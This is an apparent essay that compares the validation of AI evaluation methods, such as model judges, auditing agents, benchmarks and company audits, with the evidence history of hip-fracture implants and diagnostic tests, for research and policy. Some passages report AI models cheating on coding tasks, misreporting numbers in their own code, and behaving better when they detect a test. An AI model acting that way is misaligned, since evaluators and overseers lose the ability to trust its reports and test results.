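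Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, made a similar point about the METR arrangement, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). She said that evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat matter as well as access. METR has been cautious about the word "audit". In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it hadn't meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

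### The case for auditing now

Brundage and colleagues accept many of these weaknesses and still want audits to spread quickly. The pre-2026 arrangements they describe were mostly private contracts that let developers influence when an assessment happened, what it covered and what became public. Even weak audits would improve on those arrangements, as long as people don't mistake them for strong ones.

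Their four assurance levels, which show how much an auditor took on trust, are meant to prevent that mistake. They recommend the first level for frontier developers generally and say the most advanced companies should soon reach the second, where auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine risks across the whole organisation. But the levels don't measure how often auditors are right, and an audit with excellent access could still use a bad test.

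Brundage and colleagues also recommend rules that would address some of the criticisms. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving to or from a company they might audit. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Findings would expire when the facts behind them changed, which for an AI system might be within days or weeks. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, so they have both experience of auditing and a stake in its growth.

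Auditors can probably learn some of what they need to know only by doing audits. METR's first months with high-level access at Anthropic showed how much a company would redact, and gave both sides a practical example to improve on. Brundage and colleagues want companies to run early trials of the third and fourth levels because nobody yet knows how to carry them out.

But auditors learn much less from practice if nobody checks their findings. New York employers had been publishing bias audits for more than two years when the state's review found that the city had missed most of the possible violations at the companies it examined. If AI companies paid separate teams to repeat even a few audits, the results would show whether auditors agree before more laws depend on their findings.

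## Where the AI cases match fixation and where they do not

The six cases have different gaps in their evidence.

| Case | Comparison with doing without | Head-to-head evidence | Outcome evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screws and fixed-angle plates | One randomised trial of surgery, with 23 patients | 38 studies, low certainty at best | Perhaps little or no difference in deaths or further surgery |
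| Intramedullary nails | Four randomised trials of surgery, with 405 patients | 76 studies, moderate certainty for several outcomes | Little or no difference in deaths, more new fractures and fewer infections with nails |
| Attack success rates and model judges | None known | Several studies of judges on the same answers, with results that vary by task | None known |
| Auditing agents | People found more failures with the agents' help | AuditBench, with 56 models but only 14 hidden behaviours | None known |
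| Benchmarks | None known | An index and grading by hand, compared on two pairs of models | None known |
| Outside audits | Developers fixed faults that government testers found, but there was no control group | None known | None known, even for New York City's hiring audits |

The surgical evidence is uncertain, but it covers deaths, repeat operations and walking. Nobody has comparable figures for the methods used to evaluate AI. Uplift trials measure what people achieve with an AI model, but they test the model, not the benchmark used to judge it.

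### What the cases have in common

In both surgery and AI, methods spread because someone made them easy to use. The AO supplied matching instruments and taught surgeons to use them. Anthropic released Petri for free with ready-made seed instructions, and a researcher can turn a general-purpose model into a judge by writing a page of guidance. The two cases differ most in training, since the AO sold its instruments only to people who had taken a course, while anyone can download Petri.

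Outside audits are spreading through laws and company commitments, but Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) reported that no standard exists for a rigorous audit. The AO, by contrast, had settled on a technique before it taught one.

Good results on the bench have also failed to carry over into use. The two-screw nail gripped better in the laboratory and left patients walking no better. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, explain why this should be expected of AI. They write a deployed system's behaviour as:

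B = f(M, S, C)

M is the model. S is everything a company builds around it, such as instructions, memory and tools. C is the setting, including who uses and supervises the system. Two hospitals could run the same model, but one might pass questions straight to it while the other makes it ask about allergies and current medicines before it gives advice. A test of the model alone would give both hospitals the same score.

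Vishwarupe and colleagues also examined 16 benchmarks and found that none scored whether an answer helps the user to check it. They chose the benchmarks for relevance, so the 16 aren't a representative sample. They then gave three leading models the same instructions to support checking. One model's score rose to the maximum, while another's didn't change. This is direct evidence that the effect of the instructions depends on the model, so a company can't safely assume that a safeguard it tested on one model will work on the next.

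In all these fields, redesign can leave a study's results out of date. Surgeons can say that an unfavourable trial tested an old nail, and Petri's users can say that AuditBench tested an old version of Petri. Medical tests have the same problem, and Mallett, Taylor and colleagues told the *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2020* symposium that tests or treatments can change while researchers are still following the patients.

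### A treatment and a test

A serious objection to using fixation as a precedent is that an implant treats the patient, while an evaluation only produces information. In that respect an evaluation is more like an X-ray than a plate or a nail, and an X-ray can be accurate without doing anyone any good.

Researchers evaluate medical tests differently from treatments. They usually start with an accuracy study, giving the same patients both the new test and the reference standard to measure the new test's sensitivity and specificity. They may then check whether seeing the results changes doctors' decisions. In a test-treatment trial, they randomly assign patients to different tests, doctors treat the patients based on the results, and the researchers measure how the patients fare. According to *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs*, even an accurate test shouldn't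 be in routine use if it doesn't improve patients' health.

A test's accuracy alone can mislead, because the benefit to patients also depends on what happens after the test. *Assessing the value of diagnostic tests* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Hyde and colleagues, 2012) describes a trial of PET scans for patients with lung cancer. The scans identified people whose cancer had spread too far for surgery to help, but surgeons still wanted to confirm the findings by operating, so just as many patients had their chests opened. In another trial, a special light helped doctors find and treat more early bladder tumours, and fewer tumours came back.

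A test can also find more of something that doesn't matter. *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials* (Rodger, Ramsay and Fergusson, 2012) discusses a trial in which adding a blood test to ultrasound found 4% more leg clots than repeated ultrasound. The patients did no better, probably because the extra clots were small, in the calf, and needed no treatment. Similarly, an auditing agent that finds more of a model's quirks than its rival may be no more useful if the extra quirks are harmless.

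For an AI evaluation, the share of harm prevented is roughly:

share of faults found × share of findings acted on × share of fixes that work

Suppose a test finds 80% of faults, developers act on half of the findings, and 60% of the fixes work (invented figures). The test prevents 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 24%, of the harm. A test that finds 90% of faults would raise this to only 27%. If developers acted on every finding from the original test, the share would double to 48%. Comparing tests is therefore only part of the job, and at some companies other parts may be more urgent.

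An implant can harm a patient directly, but the main danger of an evaluation is false reassurance. A weak test can do more harm than no test if people trust it too much. Suppose 10 of 100 models have a serious fault, and a test catches four of them, which the developers hold back. If passing the test persuades the developers to give the other models twice as many users, the six faulty models that passed will reach more people than all 10 would have without the test.

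### Why medicine has few outcome trials of tests

Test-treatment trials need many patients because the choice of test can affect a patient's treatment only if the tests disagree. Suppose the right treatment lowers the risk of a bad outcome from 30% to 20%. A trial of the treatment needs about 290 patients per group, by the formula used earlier for hip implants. If two tests disagree about only one patient in ten, the difference between the groups shrinks to about one percentage point, even if the new test is always right, and a trial comparing the tests needs about 33,000 patients per group.

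Researchers rarely get near that. *Test-treatment RCTs are susceptible to bias* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Dinnes and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 103 of these trials, which had a median of 309 patients, and rated 101 of them at risk of bias. This was often because patients and doctors knew which test they were using, which is hard to avoid when a doctor has to act on the result.

A separate *systematic survey of randomized trials* of diagnostic tests also included 103 trials. Only 12 reported statistically significant results. Of the 41 that measured deaths, one did, and chance alone would produce about two. Most of the trials were probably too small to detect a realistic benefit, so these results don't show that tests are useless.

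Researchers often measure doctors' decisions instead of patients' outcomes, which is quicker. But in a large sample of trials cited in *Systematic review of the effects of care provided with and without diagnostic clinical prediction rules*, a test's effects on further testing and treatment didn't correlate with its effects on patients.

Medicine mostly lacks outcome trials for its own tests, so it would be unfair to demand them for every AI evaluation before anyone uses it. It is more reasonable to ask for accuracy studies, and AI evaluation still has too few of them.

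### The stage each AI method has reached

Comparative testing has gone furthest for model judges. Researchers have measured how often these judges agree with people on many tasks, and have run rival judges on the same answers. The reference standard is often unreliable because experts disagree about which answers are harmful, but a developer can still measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity on its own system.

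Auditing agents are early in the same stage. AuditBench measured how often an agent finds planted faults, but only a handful of tests have included clean models, so there is little evidence on false alarms.

For most benchmarks, researchers have barely begun to compare scores with what happens in realistic use. Uplift trials could provide the reference standard for benchmarks that measure how well models help people, if researchers ran enough trials on different models.

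Outside audits of AI companies have no accuracy studies, and nobody has checked whether two independent teams would reach the same finding.

Developers have already begun to act on the results of AI tests, although nobody yet knows how accurate most of the tests are. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests, and Anthropic uses Petri when it assesses models for release.

No AI method has reached the stage of outcome trials. Nobody could run one on company audits by randomising the leading developers, because there are only about five. But thousands of businesses use chatbots, and researchers could randomly offer some of these businesses an audit and count complaints and errors over the next year. For the leading developers, decision models, as Ferrante di Ruffano, Hyde and colleagues call them, are probably more practical. They combine separate evidence on accuracy, decisions and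 treatment to estimate the final effect.

### Failures that nobody notices

When an implant works loose, the patient usually has pain and comes back, and an X-ray shows the problem. Surgeons can't easily see that one implant fails slightly more often than another, but they can recognise most individual failures. In contrast, an evaluator who misses a fault in an AI system may never find out about it.

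*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives a good example. While measuring how often AI models cheat on coding tasks, peralice reviewed some runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating by Claude Fable 5.2. The model's explanations were convincing enough that the grader seemed to be wrong. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. The grader was right, but peralice had nearly dismissed its finding after skimming the evidence.

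Reports collected after a medical product goes on sale can sometimes uncover rare harms. Weidinger and colleagues describe how an American database of such reports helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and new dosing advice for the group most affected, males aged 12 to 17. They want similar monitoring of AI systems after release. This would help detect failures that users notice, such as an agent deleting files, but it would be much less useful for detecting slightly biased advice, because each user sees only a few answers and has no reason to suspect a pattern.

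### Models that respond to being tested

Patients and surgeons may behave differently in a trial, but bone heals the same way whether or not anyone is studying it. An AI model's answers, by contrast, can change in response to cues about who is asking or signs that the model is being tested.

In August 2026 the non-profit AI lab Transluce published a study of this, *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues. They gave Claude models the same questions while changing the supposed user's name, email address and job. (Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, already gives the model the email address of anyone logged into an Anthropic account.) The study used 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from outside AI, and ordinary Americans. For each identity, the models predicted their own behaviour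 in dilemmas, estimated their chances of answering hard exam questions correctly, graded answers, and responded to potentially harmful requests.

The average effects were small. With well-known AI people rather than ordinary users, the model was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said and 1.5 points less confident of solving a hard problem. Its grades were 0.11 points lower out of ten.

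A few people had much larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5.0 points, nearly eight standard deviations outside the usual spread. The model was 7.3 points less likely to treat Askell's borderline requests with suspicion, but 14 points more likely to be suspicious of such requests from the linguist Emily Bender. Safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities and eight of the ten with the largest overall effects. Zhong and colleagues found no sign that any of these people had sought special treatment, and think training produced it by accident.

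These results give only mild reason to doubt existing tests. Most of the measures concern what a model predicts or how it grades, not how it behaves in important work, and small pilot studies of more clear-cut tasks found no effect. A drop of 0.11 points in a model judge's grades would rarely change which of two systems scored higher. Three of the four detailed scoring guides that the researchers tried closed the gap in grades, so evaluators may be able to remove some of the effect with little effort.

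More worryingly, the signs are disappearing. When Zhong and colleagues tested 24 models, the user's identity appeared in 64% of GLM-4.6's written reasoning and 30% of Claude Opus 4.5's. It appeared less than 3% of the time in the reasoning of the latest GPT and Claude models, though their answers still shifted. An evaluator who looks for signs of the shift in these models' reasoning will mostly find none.

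Telling a model that it is in a test can have a far larger effect. In a task that invites cheating, peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The newer model's lead was 23 points without the line and 46 with it. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The drop comes from a single task, and peralice tried only this line because it was the most telling of the prompt changes in an earlier post. If the result holds more widely, a comparison of two models could depend heavily on how obvious the test is.

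In its own audits, Anthropic looked inside Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs that the model took the situation for a test and let that shape a real choice. It found them in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little idea of how this changed the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because readers need the size and direction of the effect to know how far to discount a good score. OpenAI also acknowledges that models' awareness of being evaluated has influenced the results of alignment tests.

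There is no agreed remedy. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that sampling ordinary conversations won't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, so auditors will probably need to sample ordinary conversations, also test for problems that haven't yet occurred, and compare the results.

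### Months instead of decades

Surgeons have used the sliding hip screw since 1964, so a ten-year trial of it could still produce useful results. AI evaluators have much less time. Four days before Fable 5.2 was tested, peralice published a post about models that often keep cheating even when they are obviously in a test. Fable 5.2 was the first model that peralice had seen change its behaviour.

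A comparison of evaluation methods could stay useful after the models in it are replaced, as long as the better method on one model is usually better on the next. The evidence on this is mixed. In Transluce's study, Askell's name lowered confidence in 22 of the 24 models, so the general effect carried over, but the ranking of names varied between models. Askell's name had the largest overall effect on Claude but ranked 45th on GLM-5.2, where the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's came first. An evaluator who had tested Claude and then checked GLM-5.2 with Askell's name alone would have missed most of the problem.

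Evaluators will therefore have to repeat their comparisons on new models. How much of a burden that is depends on the cost.

### The price of a comparison

Surgeons had a good reason for not knowing which hip implant was better. The FAITH Investigators note that earlier reviewers had pooled 28 fixation trials with a total of 5,547 patients and found no technique better than another, but the largest trial had only 410 patients. Distinguishing a 20% reoperation rate from a 22% rate would take about 13,000 patients, because each broken hip gets only one implant.

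Two AI tests can examine the same system, which makes comparisons far more efficient. Suppose one model judge gets 20% of answers wrong and another gets 22% wrong, the same difference as between the implants. They make most of their mistakes on the same answers. On 2% of answers only the first is wrong, and on 4% only the second is. With b and c for those two shares, the number of answers needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is roughly:

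n = 7.85 × [(b + c) − (b − c)²] ÷ (b − c)²

This gives 7.85 × 0.0596 ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,170 answers. People would have to label them all, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected more than five times as many labels, and there is no two-year wait to see which answers fail.

Computing costs are also modest by the standards of medicine. Weidinger and colleagues report that running HELM, a large set of benchmarks, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for commercial models and took 20,000 hours on specialised chips for the others. They give these figures to show how expensive AI evaluation has become, since researchers could run older benchmarks on a laptop, but the expense is still trivial for a company that spends billions on data centres.

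Running a test costs much less than building a good reference standard. AuditBench took 11,648 runs, but it had so few hidden behaviours that more runs on the same models wouldn't have made the results much more general. Trials with people are expensive, as the laboratory study of novices showed, and a second full audit of an AI company would need another expert team with access to its secrets.

So cost is a poor excuse for publishing a success rate from an unchecked judge or relying on an auditing agent that nobody has compared with its rivals, though it is a much better excuse for the lack of outcome trials.

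### How good fixation's own evidence is

A sceptic could say, with good reason, that the precedent is weaker than it looks, because nobody properly established that fixation is better than treatment without it. Handoll and Parker's Cochrane review, *Conservative versus operative treatment for hip fractures in adults*, found too little evidence to say whether surgery is better than traction and bed rest.

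The evidence on other fractures has the same gap. *Valgus-impacted subcapital neck of femur fractures* covers breaks in which the ball of the hip has been pushed firmly onto the neck of the bone. None of the 46 studies it included was a randomised trial comparing surgery with no surgery. *A systematic review of cost-effectiveness, comparing traction to intramedullary nailing* looked at broken thigh-bone shafts in poorer countries and found no randomised trials. Only one of its 13 cohort studies, which follow groups of patients over time, compared traction with nailing.

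However, some effects are large enough to see without randomisation. In a 1996 study included in the review of impacted fractures, the bone slipped out of place in 24 of 122 patients who had no operation. The bone slipped or the implant failed in only 1 of the 125 who had surgery. Differences between the patients are unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the study is good evidence that fixation holds the bone in place. It is weak evidence that fixation saves lives, because 14% of patients died without surgery and 10% with it, a gap that chance or differences between the patients could easily explain.

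If surgeons could reasonably operate without large trials because they saw the benefit for themselves, evaluators can also rely on what they see when they find a fault. A red team that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon can show the answer to an expert, and the developer can check whether a fix stops it. They don't need a trial to establish that the failure was real. But when a test finds nothing, evaluators can't tell from the result whether the model is safe or the test missed its faults.

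## When it is reasonable to adopt a method before comparing it

Surgeons who fixed broken hips before anyone had compared the implants weren't necessarily being careless. They could have defended themselves with an argument that has four premises:

- Using this kind of method is better than doing without it.
- The rival versions differ little, or nobody can predict which is better.
- Waiting for a comparison costs more than picking the wrong version.
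- Users can switch later if they picked badly.

If all four are true, it makes sense to pick a version and start using it before comparing it with its rivals, as long as the comparison still happens along the way.

### What a trial is worth

Suppose each use of a method gives 10 units more benefit than using nothing. A rival is equally likely to be 1 unit better or 1 unit worse per use. People would use one of the two 1,000 times a year for ten years, and a trial to find out which is better would take two years.

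If people go without both methods until the trial ends, they lose:

2 × 1,000 × 10 = 20,000 units

The trial helps only if the rival turns out to be better, which has a 50% chance. People would then gain 1 unit in each of the 8,000 remaining uses, so the expected gain is:

0.5 × 8,000 × 1 = 4,000 units

Going without the method until the trial ends therefore loses 20,000 units to gain 4,000, while using it during the trial gains the same 4,000 and loses nothing. Economists call the 4,000 the value of information. A trial is worth running only if this value exceeds its cost. *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information* explains that this cost includes any health benefits that patients miss while they wait. Real trials are worth somewhat less than the example suggests, because they can give the wrong answer or no clear answer, as small hip trials often did.

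The result is very different if nobody knows whether the method works at all. Suppose it is equally likely to help by 10 units or harm by 10. The expected loss from waiting is then zero, because the possible benefit and harm cancel out. A trial that shows which is true is worth up to 0.5 × 8,000 × 10, or 40,000 units, since people can use the method for eight years if it helps and avoid it if it harms.

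Most real cases are in between. The table shows the expected benefit over ten years for different chances that the method helps. It assumes that the trial's result is always correct and that the trial involves too few people to affect the totals.

| Chance that the method helps | Adopt it and never test it | Wait for the trial | Adopt it while the trial runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
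| 60% | 20,000 | 48,000 | 52,000 |
| 90% | 80,000 | 72,000 | 88,000 |

Health economists call the last two options "only in research" and "approval with research". Approval with research does best in this table whenever the method is more likely to help than harm. But *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* lists cases where waiting may be better, including when a decision is hard to reverse and when approval would make it harder to collect more data.

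The example shows both exceptions. If adopting the method makes a trial impossible, the people who adopt it get the result in the "never test" column, and waiting is better unless the method has more than about an 83% chance of helping. Something like this happened with broken hips, since few patients would now agree to weeks in bed so that researchers could test surgery. If the method has a 60% chance of helping, adopting early gains only 4,000 units over waiting, with a 40% chance of having to drop the method later. If dropping it loses more than 10,000 units, waiting is better.

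### Implants that were hard to take back

The argument for early adoption is fairly strong for screws and fixed-angle plates. The alternative was traction, the two implants seem to give similar results, and nobody could have known in advance which was better. The argument is much weaker for intramedullary nails, because surgeons who waited could keep using a sliding hip screw.

Rival implants often seem to differ little in hip replacement too. Matar, Platt and colleagues (2020), in *Overview of Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Total Hip Arthroplasty (34,020 Patients)*, found that only 61 of 312 trials reported statistically significant differences. The trials averaged 109 patients, so many would have missed an important difference. Still, large differences between the usual options are probably uncommon.

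Uncommon differences between methods can do a lot of damage, as happened with metal-on-metal hip implants. Manufacturers developed these in the 1990s for younger patients who wanted to stay active. The smooth metal surfaces were supposed to wear less than other materials, and early follow-up studies were encouraging. DePuy, a division of Johnson & Johnson, brought one design, the ASR, to market in 2003. In some patients its surfaces wore quickly and released tiny metal particles, which can inflame and destroy the surrounding tissue.

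Graves (2011), in *What is happening with hip replacement?*, reports that about 93,000 people worldwide had received an ASR hip implant by the time DePuy recalled it in August 2010. Surgeons in Australia had already replaced or repaired 13.6% of the conventional version and 11.1% of the resurfacing version (which caps the ball of the joint instead of replacing it) within six years. Maniatopoulos, Hopkins and colleagues (2019), in *Framing the failure of medical implants*, report that the share replaced or repaired later reached 44% at ten years, compared with a British guideline of less than 5%.

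A surgeon can stop using an implant immediately, but patients who already have it need another operation to replace it, which can be dangerous. *Outcomes After Metal-on-metal Hip Revision Surgery Depend on the Reason for Failure* estimates that surgeons put in about 1.5 million large metal-on-metal hips worldwide, and that at least 80% are still in place. In early reports on patients who had a second operation because of metal debris, half had major complications and more than a third needed yet another operation.

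The ASR was a poor candidate for early adoption because other hip replacements already worked well. Australian rules at the time didn't require manufacturers to provide clinical evidence on a new hip or knee implant before selling it. Graves, writing after the recall, wanted stricter requirements. Stricter requirements seem right for a device that is hard to remove and is used in place of one that works well.

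Even harmless habits can be hard to change. *De-implementation of expensive blood saving measures in hip and knee arthroplasties* describes a trial that Dutch researchers planned in at least 20 hospitals to find out how to persuade surgeons to give up two expensive ways of saving blood during hip and knee replacements.

### The same premises for AI evaluation

Testing AI models is probably better than not testing them if developers use the tests to look for faults. The benefit is less certain when developers release a model more widely because it passed, since a weak test can give false reassurance.

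The assumption that rival methods differ little is much less plausible for AI tests. In AuditBench, for example, the best tool raised an agent's success rate by 22.5 percentage points over plain chat. Large differences make a comparison more valuable. If the rival in the earlier example were equally likely to be 5 units better or worse, instead of 1, the trial would be worth 20,000 units instead of 4,000. Large differences still aren't a reason to go without tests, since we may not know in advance which test is best.

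How much harm waiting does depends on whether the company releases the model in the meantime. If it does, postponing the test means releasing an untested model, which is usually worse than using an imperfect test. If it holds the model back, people lose the model's benefits for a while but nobody is exposed to its faults. In both cases, a comparison of two model judges could be quick, and it has to be, because developers change their methods so often. In the example, a two-year trial would be useless if people replaced the method after two years.

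Developers can easily switch to a better test, and can replace a model judge in an afternoon. Undoing what they did because of the old test can be much harder. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't recall the copies that other people have downloaded. So the case for adopting a test early is strongest when developers use it internally and can easily replace it, and weakest when they use it to decide whether to take an irreversible step.

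Laws that require a particular test can also be slow to change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

### How much evidence a law needs

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate advanced AI, and wrote that the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that such demands can be self-defeating, because lawmakers who wait for evidence before they make companies disclose anything may never get it. Companies don't publish everything they know, some harms are hard to measure, and there is no data on harms that have never happened.

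Casper and his co-authors also point out that industries have used this kind of demand to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The tobacco case shows that people can misuse calls for evidence, but not that everyone who asks for evidence about AI is doing so in bad faith. Casper and his co-authors warn against treating all these people as one camp.

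Casper and his co-authors mainly propose setting different standards for two kinds of rules. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules limit how developers go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition labels. The co-authors accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, which would produce better evidence. They list 15 process rules, including registering advanced models with a government, assessing risks independently, reporting incidents, and protecting whistleblowers.

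In one of the articles they criticise, published in 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors asked for strong evidence of risk before governments adopt "highly committal policy", which leaves room for lighter rules. Bommasani also helped lead the writing of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom had requested after his veto. The report counts predictions, simulations, adversarial tests and historical cases as evidence, as well as harms that have already occurred. It also recommends rules that generate more evidence, such as requirements to publish safety information, protection for outside evaluators and whistleblowers, and systems for reporting harm.

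The two groups therefore agree on more than the argument over "evidence-based" policy suggests. They don't settle how much commitment a rule has to involve before it needs strong evidence. Casper and his co-authors call the downside of registering models practically negligible, since the worst outcome is some unnecessary paperwork. That is convincing for registration, but less so for compulsory evaluations, which cost more and can give false reassurance. Process rules don't always produce much information either. Under New York City's rule, for example, few employers published audits of their hiring tools.

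People also disagree about who should have to produce the evidence. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) describes several proposals to make AI companies prove that their systems meet the rules, because companies know more about their models than regulators do. This would prevent a company from benefiting by withholding information, but it would also give companies more control over what regulators see. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) discusses "information capture", in which a regulated industry gains influence over decisions through the volume and complexity of the information it supplies. Lawmakers who put the burden on companies would still need outsiders who can check the submissions.

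*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) offers a more flexible standard. Assessors would decide how much evidence to demand based on the claim, how serious a mistake would be, who would suffer from it, whether it could be reversed, and the alternatives. If the evidence fits several possibilities, they would ask whether the same action is justified under each. This avoids holding every rule to one standard, but two assessors could easily weigh the same considerations differently.

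### Requiring a test and trusting a pass

A government that requires a test needs some evidence that the test finds real faults at a reasonable cost. Anyone who relies on a passing result needs much stronger evidence, because they have to know how many faults the test misses.

The earlier test, which catches four of the 10 faulty models in every 100, is useful because developers can fix those four. But even if it raises no false alarms, six of the 96 models that pass are faulty, so a pass lowers the chance of a serious fault only from 10% to about 6%. A test that caught 95% of the faulty models, also with no false alarms, would lower it to about 0.6%. A regulator might reasonably require either test, but would be foolish to treat the two passes as equally reassuring.

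A long run of successes can also be weaker evidence than it seems. Casper and his co-authors mention the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded on its tenth launch in 1986 after nine successes. Nine straight successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28%, because a shuttle that fails 28% of the time still has about a 5% chance of surviving nine launches. To rule out a failure rate above 1% by the same standard, engineers would need about 300 successes in a row.

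Another problem with AI tests is that the conditions of use may differ from those of the test. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, show that an auditor may need very little data to establish that a system is faulty. Auditors often choose each question based on earlier answers and stop when they have seen enough. This makes ordinary significance tests invalid, so Zhou and colleagues instead treat the audit as a series of bets.

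Suppose that a system is supposed to answer at least 90% of questions correctly in every sizeable category, and an auditor suspects that it manages only 60% in some of them. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.4 ÷ 0.1, or 4, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.67. After three wrong answers and two right ones, the stake is:

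4³ × (0.6 ÷ 0.9)² ≈ 28

If the system met the standard everywhere, the stake would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how the auditor chose the questions or decided when to stop. Five answers can therefore be enough to reject the claim that the system meets the standard. In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues sometimes reached a rigorous conclusion with as few as 20 answers.

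They also provide a test for deciding when a system has passed a particular audit. But a pass shows that the system is sound in general only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any failure that exists, so a weak auditor can run a valid test and learn very little from a pass.

According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The safeguards were a reasonable precaution whether or not the models were dangerous, so the companies didn't need to know which test was best before adding them.

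### Comparing in stages

*No surgical innovation without evaluation* (McCulloch, Altman and colleagues, 2009) proposed the IDEAL recommendations, a framework for surgeons to gather evidence while a new method spreads. It is named after the stages of idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study. Later versions added a stage for work before the first patient, and a variant for devices. The right-hand column gives a possible equivalent of each stage for an AI test.

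| Stage | In surgery | For an AI test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Preclinical studies | Trying the test on small models with planted faults |
| 1 | First use in a few patients | First use on a few real models |
| 2a | Surgeons refine the method on a small group | Developers refine the test and publish every change |
| 2b | Several hospitals agree on the method and the patients it suits | Several organisations use one version and agree on what counts as a fault |
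| 3 | A trial against standard treatment | A head-to-head comparison with an established test |
| 4 | Long-term monitoring in a registry | A record of how models that passed behave in use |

Following the stages would cost AI developers little money, since most of the extra work is record-keeping. Keeping a version of a test unchanged for long enough to compare it would be harder. Stage 3 of IDEAL is meant for methods that are already stable, but developers may never stop revising an AI test. They could instead repeat a standard comparison for each major version.

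Surgeons haven't widely adopted the IDEAL framework, according to *Examining the application of the IDEAL framework in the reporting and evaluation*. Those who use it are often still refining their methods. *Identifying and reporting modifications to surgical innovation* reviewed 104 studies that cited IDEAL and found 41 at stage 2a, the refinement stage, more than at any other stage. A voluntary framework for AI tests could easily have the same result, with many papers on refinements and few on comparisons.

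### What a registry can catch

Australia's joint replacement registry records which implant each patient receives and whether surgeons later have to replace it. Its staff first published concerns about the resurfacing version of the ASR in 2006. In 2007 they listed it as an outlier, meaning its rate of repeat surgery was more than double that of all other resurfacing implants combined, a statistically significant difference. They listed both versions as outliers in 2008 and 2009. DePuy withdrew the ASR from Australia at the end of 2009, eight months before the worldwide recall.

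Graves considers this a success, because the warnings reduced the use of the ASR in Australia and led to its recall there before anywhere else. But the registry took four years to identify the resurfacing version as an outlier, and more than 5,500 Australians had received an ASR before the recall. A registry can limit the damage from a bad implant, but it can't prevent the first patients from getting one. Its threshold is also far too high for choices like that between screws and plates, where a much smaller difference would matter.

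A registry of AI evaluations would record the version of each test, the model used as judge and its instructions, the result, what the developer did about it, and any serious faults found after release. If models that passed one test later had twice as many serious faults as models that passed another, that would be a reason to investigate the first test. The comparison would be rough, because developers might use different tests for riskier models.

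Someone would also have to record how much people use each model. A model with 40 known failures is safer than one with 20 if it has handled ten times as many tasks. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that developers may be unable to recover such information unless they plan before release to collect it. That is a reason to set up a registry early, even though the first results would be sparse.

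Developers could also use the records to improve their tests. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of AI-written code that works but that users often misunderstand. A developer who learned this from monitoring could start testing whether people can read the code, as well as whether it runs.

The main difficulties would be paying a permanent staff to check reports and persuading companies to share embarrassing failures. There are only about five leading developers, so a registry limited to their models would take years to collect enough cases. It would probably be more useful if it included the many businesses that build products on those models, since they would supply far more cases.

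### Choosing between methods at random

When surgeons already use two implants and don't know which is better, they can choose at random which one each patient gets. *Randomised controlled trial comparing hydroxyapatite coated uncemented hemiarthroplasty with cemented hemiarthroplasty* (Fernandez, Achten and colleagues, 2019) describes a plan for a trial of this kind for partial hip replacements, which surgeons can fix to the bone with or without cement.

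Such trials cost less to run within an existing programme because researchers don't have to build a new research network each time. *Randomised controlled trial comparing intraoperative cell salvage and autotransfusion with standard care* describes a trial within the World Hip Trauma Evaluation, a cohort of hip fracture patients in which researchers have run several trials.

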